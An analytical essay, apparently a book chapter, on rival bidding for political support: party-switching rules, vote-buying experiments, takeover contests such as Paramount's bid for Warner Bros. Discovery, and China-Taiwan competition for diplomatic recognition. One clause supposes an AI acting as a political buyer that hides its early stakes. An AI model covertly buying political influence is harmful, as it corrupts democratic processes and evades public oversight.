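Brazil moved much of its party switching into a fixed period before elections. According to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's political free agency has begun*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that seats won in proportional elections belong to the parties, but members can switch freely during a pre-election window. President Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party had won 33 of the 513 lower-house seats in 2018, and The Brazilian Report found that it was the largest party in the house after the 2022 window. The window closes six months before the vote, when little of the term is left, so parties are probably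 bidding mainly for candidates who can win again.

South Africa also used windows, during which politicians could cross the floor without losing their seats. They applied to local councillors from 2002 and to members of the national and provincial legislatures from 2003. In the regular windows, at least a tenth of a party's members had to leave together. A party with ten seats could lose a single member, but the governing African National Congress, with 279 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, could lose members only if at least 28 left at once. It grew to 293 seats in the 2005 window. Parliament ended floor crossing in 2009. Such a threshold protects large parties much better than small ones, so it can help a dominant party buy members from its rivals while making its own members hard to buy.

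A party leader can also change sides without breaking these rules. Nitish Kumar, the chief minister of Bihar, took his whole party from one alliance to another in 2022 and back in 2024. His legislators kept their seats because they followed the party's instructions. Where the law punishes disobedience, a buyer who wins over the leader also gets the members' votes, and a rival has to outbid that buyer for the leader or persuade members to risk their seats.

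These laws probably make it more expensive to buy a few individual legislators, which helps protect a government with a narrow majority. They do much less to stop someone from buying a large faction or its leader. They also make it harder for a government that loses members to replace them from the opposition, so it has to spend more on keeping its own.

### Independence and loyalty to voters

Critics also object that the Indian law prevents legislators from using their own judgement. A member who thinks a bill is bad for her district can lose her seat for voting against it, even if nobody has offered her anything. Roy argues in *Why anti-defection law must not be saved* that the merger exemption encourages mass defections and that Parliament should repeal the whole law because it threatens representative democracy.

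The usual reply is that members have no right to sell their seats. Altindag and Mocan make this point about Turkey, where people vote for a party list and lose their representation in parliament if a member takes the seat to another party. The argument is weaker for India's state assemblies and lower house, because voters there choose a named candidate in each district, although many may be voting for the party.

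Voters could themselves punish legislators who changed party. Desposato estimated that a Brazilian deputy with nothing to gain from switching still had a 6 per cent chance of doing so during a term if few of her voters were loyal to her party, but only a 0.2 per cent chance if many were. Turkish voters did not punish switchers, though, perhaps because the switchers no longer needed the votes of those who felt betrayed.

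A narrower law could answer much of the objection by leaving members free to vote against their party on ordinary bills, while requiring those who change party to resign and stand again, as an Indian constitutional commission proposed in 2002. Members could still change their minds, but a buyer would also have to win over their voters. The Karnataka by-elections suggest that buyers can often do this. The law also would not apply to a leader who takes the whole party with him.

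## Elections in which several parties pay voters

A legislator who changes party does so in public, so whoever recruited her can see that she kept the bargain. In most modern elections voters mark their ballots in secret, which means a voter can take money from two parties and vote for a third without either of them knowing.

Vote buying in elections usually means handing out cash or goods before polling day. In *clientelism*, a longer relationship, politicians give supporters jobs, services or other favours in return for votes. *Is vote-buying always bad for development?*, an article from the International Growth Centre, points out that these favours come only if the politician wins, and that lasting relationships make the exchange easier to enforce. Clientelism therefore relies on promises that depend on the election result, which in theory should cost parties more than up-front payments.

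### Why parties pay for votes they cannot see

Parties could try to check how people vote, for example by asking for a photograph of the ballot paper, but this seems to be uncommon. *Is Vote Buying Effective?* (Vicente 2007) reports a survey in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off West Africa. Among respondents whose friends or relatives had received offers, only 14 per cent mentioned buyers using any such technique.

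Gifts can still work if people feel they should return a favour. *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely* (Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues, 2024) includes this sense of obligation in a model of Ugandan elections. Suppose a gift of 10 from a challenger raises a voter's opinion of him by 5. The same gift from the incumbent might raise the voter's opinion of him by 7.5, because he is better known and employs better organisers. The challenger would then have to give 15 to cancel it out. If voters felt half as obliged, every gift would have half the effect, and the candidate who gave more would lose more of his advantage.

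Some voters who take a candidate's money don't feel obliged to vote for that candidate. In the Ugandan villages that served as a comparison group, 12 per cent of people said they had taken cash from one candidate and voted for another. Voters could do this even before the secret ballot. ECPPEC, a research project on English elections, describes a by-election in which some of the people William Ewart bribed voted for his opponent, as shown by the poll book, a public record of who voted for whom.

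### Brokers, turnout and gifts as advertising

Parties try to improve their chances by paying through *brokers*, local people who know which neighbours are likely to return a favour. Blattman and colleagues interviewed 438 Ugandan brokers, and 73 per cent were confident that people who took gifts voted as agreed. Some had good reason to be confident, because 28 per cent said they had cast ballots for recipients who pretended to be illiterate so that the broker could go into the booth with them.

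But brokers have interests of their own. An article in Charles Dickens's weekly, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, describes an agent called Heal who kept at least £100 of the bribe money he was supposed to hand out. The commissioners who investigated the case thought this soon became general practice. Ugandan brokers could also hide local problems from their candidates, who might otherwise send the money elsewhere.

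A party can also pay its own supporters to turn out, which is easier to check because anyone can see who comes to the polling station. About 30 per cent of the Ugandan brokers took voters there. Turning out a supporter changes the margin by half as much as winning over a rival's voter, but the supporter doesn't need to be persuaded how to vote. Parties can pay a rival's supporters to stay at home, too, as Cox and Kousser found in New York State. In the English town of Bridgwater, according to Bridgwater Town Council, the usual way to deal with a voter who refused bribes was to get him too drunk to vote.

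A gift may also work as advertising. It shows that a candidate has money and is willing to share it, which could make his promises of later help more believable. One Ugandan broker said his side kept buying votes while it campaigned on policy, because people were not used to politicians who came with nothing. Such a gift can influence a voter even if nobody checks her ballot. When every candidate gives something, though, a gift mainly keeps a candidate from losing support for giving nothing.

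### Who gains when buying is discouraged

If gifts change votes, a campaign against them should hurt the candidates who rely on them most. Vicente tested this during São Tomé's presidential election of July 2006. He randomly chose 40 of 50 areas to receive a door-to-door campaign, and interviewed 1,034 people before and after the vote. The campaign's leaflet said that vote buying was illegal, and the campaigners added that taking a gift mattered less than voting according to one's conscience.

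Vicente found in the final version of *Is Vote Buying Effective?* (2014) that the campaign reduced the influence of money and helped the incumbent. Green, in a brief of the same title on the experiment, puts the fall in turnout at 3 to 6 percentage points, and the incumbent's gain and the challenger's loss at nearly 4 per cent each. The challenger had entered the race only about a month before the vote, so cash may have been his quickest way to catch up with a president who had been in office since 2001. These estimates are fairly uncertain because there were only ten comparison areas. In Vicente's 2007 draft, the effect on official results was only borderline significant.

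The 2016 campaign against vote buying in Uganda was far larger and had the opposite effect. In the three weeks before the general election, activists delivered leaflets, held village meetings and asked residents to pass resolutions against the practice. Blattman and colleagues randomly chose which of 918 parishes took part and how much of each the campaign covered, then surveyed 28,454 voters.

The campaign did not reduce vote buying. Only a third of the resolutions committed the village to stop selling votes, and the rest told people to "eat widely, but vote wisely", meaning that they should take the gifts and choose freely. In the comparison villages, incumbents had given people an average of 1,055 Ugandan shillings and challengers 347. Incumbents did not change their buying in response to the campaign, but challengers used it as an opportunity to give more. In villages with the campaign,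 people were about 10 per cent more likely to get a gift from a challenger, and the average value of challengers' gifts rose by 20 per cent.

Where the campaign covered a whole parish, the president's vote share was about 3.2 percentage points lower, and that of incumbent members of parliament about 4.2 points lower. Blattman and colleagues argue that the drop was too large to come from voters' changed attitudes alone, so the challengers' extra gifts and campaigning probably contributed. The evidence is stronger in the survey than in the official results, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. By 2021 the effect on the president's vote had disappeared.

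Incumbents in Uganda normally gain by moving first, because a large early operation in a village deters challengers, but in Groseclose and Snyder's model moving first is a handicap. Both effects appear here. The incumbents' early spending kept challengers away until the campaign weakened this deterrent, and then the incumbents' organisations were too large and slow to respond.

Incumbents can respond by buying more votes when they know that voters will receive information that could hurt them. In *Buying Informed Voters*, Cruz, Keefer and Labonne told voters in the Philippines about public money available to their mayors, with the candidates' full knowledge. This information tended to reduce support for incumbent mayors, so they bought more votes in the places that received it.

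### What happens when voters promise not to sell

A smaller Philippine experiment tested what voters do after taking the money. In *Temptation in Vote-Selling*, Hicken, Leider and colleagues (2017) studied 883 voters in Sorsogon City before the local elections of May 2013. They asked one group to promise not to take money from any candidate, and another to promise to vote their conscience even if they took it. A third group made no promise. Slightly more than half of those asked to make a promise agreed.

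The researchers could not see the ballots, so they counted how often people voted for someone other than the candidates they had rated highest before the election. People switch for other reasons too, but those reasons should affect all three groups equally.

| Race | Usual payment per voter | Switched, no promise | Switched, asked not to take money | Switched, asked to vote by conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
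| Mayor | 250 to 500 pesos | 10.6% | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| Vice-mayor | 250 to 500 pesos | 20.6% | 19.8% | 25.6% |
| City council | 20 to 100 pesos | 47.1% | 38.4% | 47.7% |

Asking people not to take money reduced switching in the council race by 10.9 percentage points, after allowing for differences between the groups. It made no clear difference in the races with larger payments. Asking people to vote by conscience did not reduce switching, and may have increased it. Hicken and colleagues suggest that some people thought promising to vote by conscience made it safe to accept a gift, but then felt more obliged than they had expected.

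This weakens the case for telling voters to take everyone's money and choose freely. The same advice seems to have persuaded some Ugandans to vote against candidates who had paid them, but in Uganda it came with village meetings and warnings about poor public services, while in Sorsogon it took the form of a private promise on a tablet computer.

The experiment cannot show whether incumbents or challengers gain when people stop selling votes. Fewer than 600 of the city's 84,284 registered voters were asked for a promise, too few to change the candidates' plans. Popular candidates who paid less than their rivals would probably benefit, whether or not they held office.

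### Whether competition raises the price

In nineteenth-century Britain, voters announced their choices publicly until 1872, and election inquiries recorded many bribes. The clearest sign that prices followed demand comes from Stafford. According to an account on Dickens Journals Online, the freemen, who were the men entitled to vote, voted there in alphabetical order. Votes became more valuable as the poll drew to a close, so a man whose name began with W or Y was paid more than one whose name began with A or B.

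Stafford also had a club with just enough members to decide who won a seat. It took the candidates' bribes as a lump sum and shared the money among its members. The sellers wanted a minimal winning coalition, because an extra member would have reduced everyone's share without making the group more powerful, whereas a buyer facing a rival may prefer a supermajority. Men hoping to join the club later usually voted with it for nothing. By selling together, the members also avoided undercutting one another. But this account comes from a popular magazine, published about forty years after the events.

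Other records are harder to interpret. At Grampound in 1818, the landowner Manasseh Lopes paid 40 voters £35 each, less than the £50 that his predecessor Christopher Hawkins had paid, although several candidates were standing. St Albans Museums reports that Jacob Bell spent £2,500 to win a by-election in St Albans, much of it on votes. The borough had 483 electors in 1841, so even the whole sum would have come to about £5 each. The difference between the two boroughs may be due more to the size of the electorate than to the number of buyers, since each vote is worth more where fewer are needed.

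Kam's *The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections* compiles prices and spending from more than 500 elections, but uses them to study the effects of secret voting rather than of the number of bidders. The prices come from petitions against election results, and Teorell (2016) notes that losing parties filed most of these petitions. Losers had a motive to exaggerate, and elections that nobody challenged are missing.

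Modern surveys show more clearly that competition makes vote buying more common. Vicente found more of it in closely contested parts of São Tomé. The median price people reported there was $7.10 in the parliamentary election of March 2006 and $4.20 in the presidential election that July. Three parties won at least a fifth of the vote in March, while July had only two serious candidates, so the difference fits the idea that more bidders raise the price. But it may also reflect parliament's greater power and the campaign against vote buying, which had reached most of the areas surveyed before the July vote.

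In Sorsogon, candidates sometimes paid voters a second time when they learned that a rival was offering more. This is direct evidence of bidding, though Hicken and colleagues do not say how much it raised the price. The large gap there between payments for mayor and for council probably reflects how much each office is worth. Overall, the evidence that several buyers raise the price of a vote is suggestive but thin.

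### Handouts in Mumbai

Candidates may pay voters mainly because each fears being the only one who doesn't. For *Why Are Elections Getting More Expensive in India?*, Chauchard (2018) interviewed party workers in three Mumbai constituencies about the 2014 state election. The legal spending limit was 3.5 million rupees, but the main candidates spent 10 million to 160 million. Gifts made up 19 to 64 per cent of their budgets, often as lump sums to local figures such as the presidents of housing societies. Hired crowds made up another 10 to 40 per cent.

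Chauchard argues that candidates know handouts are inefficient but are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally popular candidates each value winning at 100, and handouts cost 20. If only one of them gives handouts, he wins 80 per cent of the time. Giving is the better choice whatever the rival does, since it raises a candidate's expected gain from 50 to 60 if the rival gives nothing, and from 20 to 30 if the rival gives too. Both therefore pay, and each has an expected gain of 30 instead of the 50 he would have had if neither had paid.

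Chauchard's argument requires handouts to change votes when only one side gives them, since otherwise nobody would need to match a rival. So the experiments that found an effect do not contradict him, and the Philippine data fit his argument quite well. For *Measuring Vote-Selling* (Hicken, Leider and colleagues, 2015), interviewers rated each candidate's vote buying from 1 to 5. When another candidate was rated one point higher than a voter's favourite, the voter was about 23 percentage points more likely to switch in at least one race. Both candidates for mayor were rated close to 5, and only 12 per cent of voters switched in that race.

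The figure for the mayor's race could be low for other reasons. People may have had firmer views about the mayor, and council voters chose up to four candidates, which gave them more chances to switch. Chauchard relies on what party workers told him, and candidates who believe that handouts cancel out could be wrong. A better test would be what happens when rivals agree to stop giving handouts, but none of these researchers observed such a truce.

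Not all the money goes towards votes. In *Can't Buy a Vote*, Bjorkman (2013) traced the cash in one Mumbai ward during the 2012 city election, when wards averaged about ten candidates each. She disputes the idea that poor voters simply sell their votes to the highest bidder. Chauchard likewise found that hired crowds were mostly poor people with time to spare, and that candidates paid for their attendance rather than their votes. He attributes rising costs mainly to more candidates and closer races, and partly to larger constituencies and young voters who no longer follow their families' party.

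Parties can also compete with public money. Global Press Journal's *Can India's State Governments Afford Promised Cash Payouts?* reports that since 2020 candidates across India have promised cash payments to women on low incomes. Maharashtra cut its scheme by 100 billion rupees, or about $1.2 billion, in its 2025–26 budget. An ADR opinion piece, *Mumbai civic poll is latest theatre of freebie politics*, argues that such benefits stop setting parties apart once everyone offers them, so the amounts have to keep rising. Because candidates aren't spending their own money, they have little reason to agree on a limit. Voters may receive much more than they would from a broker, but they also fund the payments through taxes or worse services, and the winner can cut the payments after the election.

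### Rival payments and the voter's choice

Whether payments cancel out depends mostly on whether both sides can afford them. If handouts are twice as burdensome for one of the two candidates in the example above, he does better to give none, and his richer rival, who still pays, wins 80 per cent of the time. Payments seem to have come closer to cancelling out in Sorsogon, where both sides spent heavily, while the richer side seems to have had an advantage in rural Uganda, where incumbents gave three times as much as challengers.

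That advantage has limits. In Uganda, a campaign that covered a whole parish reduced incumbents' vote share by only 3 or 4 percentage points, even though challengers increased their own efforts. A shift that size could decide a close seat, but the president won by 25 points. In São Tomé, vote buying seems to have helped the challenger, who still lost by 61 per cent to 39.

Historical evidence also suggests that ending vote buying does not necessarily make elections fairer to challengers. Heckelman argues that the secret ballot ended direct vote buying but gave incumbents an advantage, as the campaign in São Tomé did. The end of bribery did not make money less important either. Cagé and Dewitte, in *It Takes Money to Make MPs*, found that the link between candidates' spending and votes in Britain grew much stronger after the 1880s, while campaigns moved from paid staff to advertising. Earlier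 spending may have been less effective because rivals' bribes cancelled out, but richer candidates may also have become better at choosing seats they could win.

When two parties pay about the same, voters can keep the money and choose much as they would have without it. This restores their choice only partly, because a candidate who cannot afford the usual gifts may never become a serious option. Equal payments also fail to restore choice when a broker marks the ballot or when payments change who turns out. Secret voting protects choice best when voters feel they owe nothing for a gift, and the results from Sorsogon suggest that many people overestimate how easily they can accept one without feeling obliged.

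## Takeover contests: early stakes, deterrent bids and friendly rivals

Rival bids for a listed company are usually public, unlike most offers for votes. The bidders face many sellers, each with a small say in the outcome. Control goes to whoever acquires enough shares, usually more than half, or wins a shareholder vote.

A takeover bid resembles an outcome-contingent promise because the bidder normally pays shareholders only if it gets control. A losing bidder pays little beyond legal and banking fees, so the price should again rise to roughly what winning is worth to the runner-up.

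Small shareholders also have a reason to hold out that voters lack. Suppose a share trades at 100 and would be worth 130 under new owners. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed without her does better by keeping her share than by selling it for 120. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder must offer 130 and gains nothing on the shares it buys. Bulow, Huang and Klemperer (1998), in *Toeholds and Takeovers*, credit Grossman and Hart with describing this problem. A bidder can avoid the problem if the law lets it force out the remaining shareholders once it has a large majority.

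### How a toehold changes the bidding

A *toehold* is a stake in the target that a bidder owns before it bids. The bidder then has fewer shares to buy at the higher takeover price, and if a rival wins, the bidder can sell its stake to the rival at a profit. This gives the bidder a reason to bid more than the target is worth to it.

A toehold has little effect on bidding when each bidder has its own plans for the company. Suppose the target is worth 50 a share to the first bidder, and its value to the rival is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A formula in *Merger Negotiations and the Toehold Puzzle* (Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn, 2008) gives the most the first bidder will pay, which rises from 50 to only 52.4 with a 5 per cent toehold. The rival has no reason to change its limit.

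A toehold matters much more when the company is worth the same to either bidder but neither knows exactly how much. Bulow and colleagues give an example in which a share's value is the sum of two amounts, and each bidder learns one of them. Suppose each amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The price rises until one bidder drops out. If both bidders learn that their amount is 50, each share is worth 100.

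| Toeholds of the two bidders | First bidder's limit if both learn 50 | Second bidder's limit if both learn 50 | First bidder's overall chance of winning | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% | 67 |
| 5% and 1% | 148 | 66 | 83% | 63 |
| 5% and none | 150 | 52 | 100% | 52 |
| 5% each | 105 | 105 | 50% | 73 |

*The first row assumes that both bidders follow the same strategy.*

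In the second row, the bidder with 1 per cent drops out at 66 because it fears the winner's curse. It knows that its rival bids aggressively, so if the rival gave up at 66, the rival's amount could be only about 13 and the shares would be worth just 63. The bidder with 5 per cent has much less to fear from beating such a cautious opponent, so it is willing to bid higher. It pays 66 for shares worth 100.

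These figures exaggerate what happens in real contests. In the model, a bidder's odds depend on the ratio of the two stakes even when both are tiny. Bulow and colleagues call some of the model's results quantitatively implausible. Real targets are usually worth somewhat different amounts to different bidders, which weakens the effect of the stakes.

The target's board can respond by helping the weaker bidder. In the third row, the other shareholders own 95 of every 100 shares and collect about 4,980 for them. If they gave five shares to the second bidder, they would have only 90 left to sell, but the average price would rise to 73 and they would collect about 6,570.

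A toehold can also give a bidder that is sure to lose a reason to bid. Suppose both bidders know that the company is worth 100 a share to one of them and 80 to the other. Without a stake, the weaker bidder stays out if bidding costs anything. With even a small stake, it may bid the price up to just under 100 and then sell its shares to the winner. Bulow and colleagues attribute this result to Hirshleifer.

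### Why most bidders start without a stake

Despite these advantages, toeholds are rare. Betton and colleagues examined more than 10,000 first bids for American listed companies between 1973 and 2002. Only 13 per cent of the bidders had a toehold, and 3 per cent had bought shares in the six months before bidding. The average toehold was 20 per cent of the company. Half of hostile bidders, those the target's management opposed, had a toehold.

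Betton and colleagues attribute this pattern to managers' reactions. Managers who value their jobs and perks may see a toehold as aggressive because it makes the bidder more likely to win and remove them. Some would talk to a bidder without a stake but refuse one that has already bought shares. A bidder that is refused can lose the chance of a *termination fee*, which a target agrees to pay if it later abandons a friendly deal. The fee is valuable because as many as 30 per cent of contests end with no bidder winning. In that case, a toehold brings no comparable payment, and the target's shares on average lose whatever they gained during the contest.

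A bidder should therefore buy either no toehold or one large enough to make up for a refusal. Betton and colleagues put that threshold at an average of about 9 per cent. If the managers would fight any bidder, the bidder loses no goodwill by buying a toehold, which fits the fact that toeholds are common in hostile bids. Hostile bids and toeholds also became less common over the same period.

Earlier research generally found that bidders with toeholds won more often, but disagreed about whether target shareholders received more or less. One possible reason, from the model of Bulow and colleagues, is that unequal stakes tend to lower the price, while equal stakes can raise it. Bidders also choose when to buy a stake, so a simple comparison of contests with and without toeholds may mislead.

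### Opening bids that deter rivals

A rival usually has to spend money investigating a target before it can bid sensibly. *A Theory of Preemptive Takeover Bidding* (Fishman, 1988) uses this cost to explain why some bidders open with a high price instead of starting low and raising it if someone else appears. A high opening bid suggests the bidder values the target highly, so the rival may decide an investigation is not worth the expense.

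Suppose two bidders each value a target at some amount above its current share price, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The first bidder knows its own value, but the second must spend 1.5 to learn its own. If the first bidder values the target at 70 or more, it can open with a premium of 45.5. The second bidder can then expect to gain no more than the 1.5 it would spend, so it stays away. A first bidder with a value of 60 would not copy this bid, because it would gain 14.5, compared with an average of 18 from opening low and facing competition.

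The shareholders receive 45.5 when the first bid deters the second bidder, slightly less than the average of about 48.5 they would have received if the second bidder had always investigated. But without a second bidder, they might have received almost nothing above the current price. As in Groseclose and Snyder's model, the rival raises the price without making an offer.

The form of payment can also deter rival bidders. Fishman (1989), in *Preemptive Bidding and the Role of the Medium of Exchange in Acquisitions*, argued that a cash offer deters competition by signalling a high valuation, while an offer of the bidder's own shares leads the target's managers to accept or reject the deal more efficiently.

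### White knights

A *white knight* is a friendly bidder that a target company's board invites to compete with an unwelcome one. Its bid can raise the price, but the managers may have chosen it because it will let them keep their jobs.

Suppose the hostile bidder would pay a premium of 60 and the white knight 55. In an open auction, the hostile bidder wins at about 55. If the board's resistance adds 10 to the hostile bidder's costs, that bidder drops out at 50 and the white knight wins at that price. The shareholders get about 5 less than in the open auction, and the managers keep their jobs. Even so, the shareholders may do better than if the hostile bidder had faced no rival.

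Betton and colleagues found that a second bidder was six times as likely to win when the target was hostile to the first. They suggest that the cost of overcoming resistance may be one reason. Their figures do not show whether shareholders would have received more from the first bidder.

### Who keeps the gains

Competition seems to move money from buyers to sellers. Bradley, Desai and Kim (1988), in *Synergistic gains from corporate acquisitions*, found that successful bids made directly to shareholders raised the combined value of the two companies by an average of 7.4 per cent. When several bidders competed, the target's shareholders gained more and the acquirer's gained less. More generally, acquirers' share prices change little on average when they announce a bid, so the sellers collect most of the gain.

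It is harder to tell how much of the sellers' gain comes from rivalry. Attractive companies draw more bidders and might have sold for more anyway. A bid can also reveal that the market had undervalued a company. Malmendier (2012) found that targets of failed cash offers were still worth 15 per cent more after the deal collapsed, while targets of failed share offers fell back to their earlier value. Part of the premium in a cash bid may therefore reflect new information about the company rather than the contest for control.

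Comparing contests that have one visible bidder with those that have several can also understate the effect of competition, because a lone bidder may already have raised its price to keep others away. Betton and colleagues say merger talks take place in the "shadow" of an auction. Under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, a board that has agreed to a deal must still consider better offers until the shareholders approve it. In their sample, the approval process took five months on average for successful first bidders, which gave rivals plenty of time to make an offer.

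Boone and Mulherin (2007), in *How Are Firms Sold?*, looked at what happened before takeovers became public. Boards had privately auctioned about half of the companies among several bidders and negotiated with a single bidder for the rest. Shareholders gained about as much either way. This fits the idea that a lone bidder pays more because rivals could still bid, although boards may also have skipped the auction when the first offer was already good.

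A lone bidder may offer a high price to deter rivals or to win over a stubborn board, so a high premium alone is poor evidence that the bidder feared competition. Dimopoulos and Sacchetto (2014), in *Preemptive Bidding, Target Resistance, and Takeover Premiums*, built a model to separate the two explanations.

### The contest for Warner Bros. Discovery

Resistance and rivalry both raised the price of Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN, in 2025 and 2026. The bidders were Netflix and Paramount, which David Ellison controlled with backing from his father, Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison. The table shows how the contest unfolded, based on company statements, mainly Paramount's *Proxy Statement* (2026).

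| Date | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | Last closing price before news of a bid | $12.54 |
| 14 September | Paramount's first offer, 60 per cent in cash | $19 |
| 30 September | Paramount's second offer | $22 |
| 13 October | Paramount's third offer | $23.50 |
| 20 November | Paramount's fourth offer | $25.50 |
| 20 November | Netflix's first offer, for the studios and streaming business only | $27 |
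| 1 December | Paramount's fifth offer, all in cash | $26.50 |
| 4 December | Paramount's sixth offer, all in cash | $30 |
| 5 December | Netflix and the board announce a deal for the studios and streaming business | $27.75, plus shares in the cable networks |
| 8 December | Paramount takes its offer directly to shareholders | $30 |
| 26 February 2026 | The board judges Paramount's new offer superior | $31 |

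Paramount raised its offer from $19 to $23.50 while it was the only known bidder and the board kept refusing. Warner Bros. Discovery (2026) reports that Netflix and another large media company made contact only on 16 October, after press reports of Paramount's interest. Paramount then added $7.50. The board's resistance may not explain all of the first $4.50 increase, because Paramount also had a reason to pay for an early deal. Warner Bros. Discovery was planning to split in two, and its board expected more potential buyers after the split.

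The public also saw only part of the competition. The company and its advisers had contacted 13 potential buyers by early November, and four submitted bids on 20 November.

The board first chose Netflix, although the two sides disagreed about which offer was worth more. Netflix's deal left shareholders with the cable networks, which Paramount valued at about $1 a share. One method the target's advisers used gave $0.72 to $1.65, but the board relied on others that gave higher figures. In January the board rejected Paramount again, even though Larry Ellison had personally guaranteed the money. The board objected to the offer's costs, risks and uncertainties, according to Axios' *Warner Bros. Discovery board again rejects Paramount's hostile bid* (2026). Netflix was much like a white knight, except that it had approached the company on its own initiative.

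In February, Netflix gave the target's board seven days to talk to Paramount. Paramount (2026) then offered $31 a share, promised to pay $7 billion if regulators blocked the deal, and agreed to cover the $2.8 billion the target owed Netflix for ending their agreement. Netflix had four business days to match the offer but declined the same day. Netflix (2026) said the deal no longer made financial sense at that price.

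The termination fee, about $1.07 a share, raised the cost of winning but went to the losing bidder rather than the sellers. The deal closed on 6 October 2026, and Parlevliet (2026) reports in *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery Merger Closes* that shareholders received just under $31.02 a share in cash. The cents above $31 were a fee for the time the deal took to close.

The sellers clearly gained from the competition, since the final price was almost two and a half times the share price before the first reports. It is too early to know whether Paramount overpaid.

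### What carries over to politics

Takeover law gives rivals a chance to respond. Bidders have to disclose their stakes, and Cramton and Schwartz (1991), in *Using Auction Theory to Inform Takeover Regulation*, note that American law keeps takeover bids open for at least 20 business days. Someone who bribes a legislator has every reason to hide the offer and may need only one night to make the deal. Rivals who don't know about the offer can't outbid it, and a high opening price can't deter them. Early stakes held by a political buyer, including an AI, may also stay hidden until the contest begins.

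Courts also enforce the promises that bidders make, whereas Montesinos could not rely on them to enforce his deals with the Peruvian legislators he bought. Paramount had signed an agreement not to make a hostile bid, but Warner Bros. Discovery's *Additional Proxy Materials* (2026) show that such agreements with four potential buyers lapsed once the company signed a deal with anyone.

A company's board has a legal duty to its shareholders, while the leader of a party or faction may be free to sell its support for personal gain without telling anyone. Warner Bros. Discovery reports that the Ellisons told its chief executive, David Zaslav, that he would receive several hundred million dollars if a deal went through. Paramount also offered him a post as joint chief executive. Zaslav told the Ellisons that discussing his pay would be inappropriate, and he informed the board of the offer. The board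 then rejected Paramount's next two bids.

Shareholders in the same class also normally receive the same price. Those who opposed the sale received the same $31 as those who voted for it. A political buyer, however, can pay only the members whose votes it needs, while the others bear the consequences without payment.

Like a takeover bidder, a lobby bears a cost in preparing its bid, because it has to learn what each legislator wants before it can compete for her vote. It may decide not to compete if a rival already seems committed to spending heavily. Governments that want competition could therefore reduce the cost of preparing a bid or pay part of it, much as a target's board can help a weaker bidder.

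Toeholds carry over less well to politics. A lobby that already has the support of 20 legislators needs to buy fewer votes, but it usually collects nothing if a rival wins. Rival lobbies also tend to want opposite outcomes, so a lobby learns little about what winning is worth to it from how eager its rival is. The closest match is a small party that wants to lead a government but could also sell its support to a competitor. It can keep raising its demands during coalition talks because it may profit even if another party leads.

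## Rival powers bidding for client states and diplomatic recognition

A small state with little to export can still sell political support. It can recognise one of two rival governments, vote as a larger power wishes in an international organisation, or let that power use a military base. The larger state that pays for this is a *patron*, and the smaller one is its *client*. Unlike a shareholder who accepts a takeover bid, a client can sell its support repeatedly by threatening to change patrons whenever it wants more. In February 2009, Kyrgyzstan announced that it would close an American air base, just as Russia promised it about $2 billion in loans and aid. The United States kept the base by raising the annual rent it paid from $17.4 million to $60 million.

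### Beijing and Taipei

The longest-running contest of this kind is between China and Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and refuses diplomatic relations with any state that recognises the government in Taipei, so every state has to choose between them. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations and relies on its allies to speak for it there. The leaders of Paraguay, Eswatini and Palau did so in September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Paraguay, Eswatini, Palau advocate for Taiwan's inclusion in UN* (2026). A small state can give such a speech as well as a large one, and its support costs much less, so most of the bidding has been for small states.

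Taiwan had 22 diplomatic allies in 2016. After Panama left in June 2017, it had 20, including the Vatican (ChinaFile, *The World Is Deserting Taiwan. How Should the U.S. Respond?*, 2017). The number fell to 15 when the Solomon Islands and Kiribati left within a week of each other (ChinaFile, *Taiwan Is Losing Allies. What Should Taipei (and D.C.) Do?*, 2019). By 5 October 2026 it was 12, seven of them in Latin America and the Caribbean (Greater Belize Media, *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize*, 2026).

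Some of the sums involved have become public.

| State that left Taiwan | Offer or request | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, 2007 | Beijing bought $300 million of government bonds and gave $130 million in aid | The agreement itself, which Costa Rica released in 2008 under a court order |
| Dominican Republic, 2018 | Beijing offered $3.1 billion in loans and investment | Taiwanese officials |
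| El Salvador, 2018 | El Salvador asked Taiwan for a large sum to develop a port | Taiwan's foreign minister |
| Kiribati, 2019 | Kiribati asked Taiwan for money to buy aircraft | Taiwan's foreign minister |
| Honduras, 2023 | Honduras asked Taiwan for $2.45 billion for a hospital, a dam and debt relief | Taiwan's foreign minister |
| Nauru, 2024 | Nauru asked Taiwan for about $83 million | Press reports citing an unnamed source |

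Taiwan turned down requests from El Salvador and Honduras, and offered Kiribati a loan instead of a gift. Its foreign minister at the time, Joseph Wu, said that Taiwan would not compete with Beijing in handing out money, and that the Salvadoran port could have left both countries in debt. Taiwanese officials had an obvious motive to make departing allies look greedy. Honduras's foreign minister disagreed with Taiwan's account, saying his government had asked Taiwan to double its annual aid of $50 million and had wanted to refinance its debt, not receive a gift of $2.45 billion. Even if the figures are right, most show what clients hoped for, not what Beijing paid. Beijing can win recognition for less than a client demanded if Taiwan has already refused to meet the demand.

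China and Taiwan have also stopped bidding for a time. After 2008, Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, sought better relations with Beijing, and both governments largely left each other's allies alone. A client that tried to sell its recognition during this truce found no buyer. When the Gambia dropped Taiwan in 2013, Beijing waited until 2016 to establish relations with it, after Taiwan had elected a president Beijing distrusted. Ten allies left Taiwan after the truce ended. Rival lobbies could collude in the same way to save money.

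Honduras may yet return to recognising Taiwan. Nasry Asfura won the presidency in 2025 after promising to restore relations, and Taiwan confirmed in June 2026 that the two governments were discussing it (Lagos, *Taiwán revela conversaciones con Honduras para restablecer relaciones diplomáticas*, 2026). Honduras denied this within days, and the Chinese embassy welcomed the denial (La Prensa, *Embajada de China respalda a Honduras por descartar vínculos con Taiwán*, 2026). In July the Honduran foreign minister said that any review would require consensus and analysis (La Prensa, *Canciller Agüero sobre Taiwán*, 2026). Focus Taiwan's *Honduran lawmaker visits Taiwan, meets with FM amid severed ties* (2026) reports that in September Taiwan's foreign minister told a visiting Honduran congressman that he was open to all possibilities. Honduras still recognises Beijing, but the uncertainty gives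 it bargaining power.

### Why the richer bidder has not won every state

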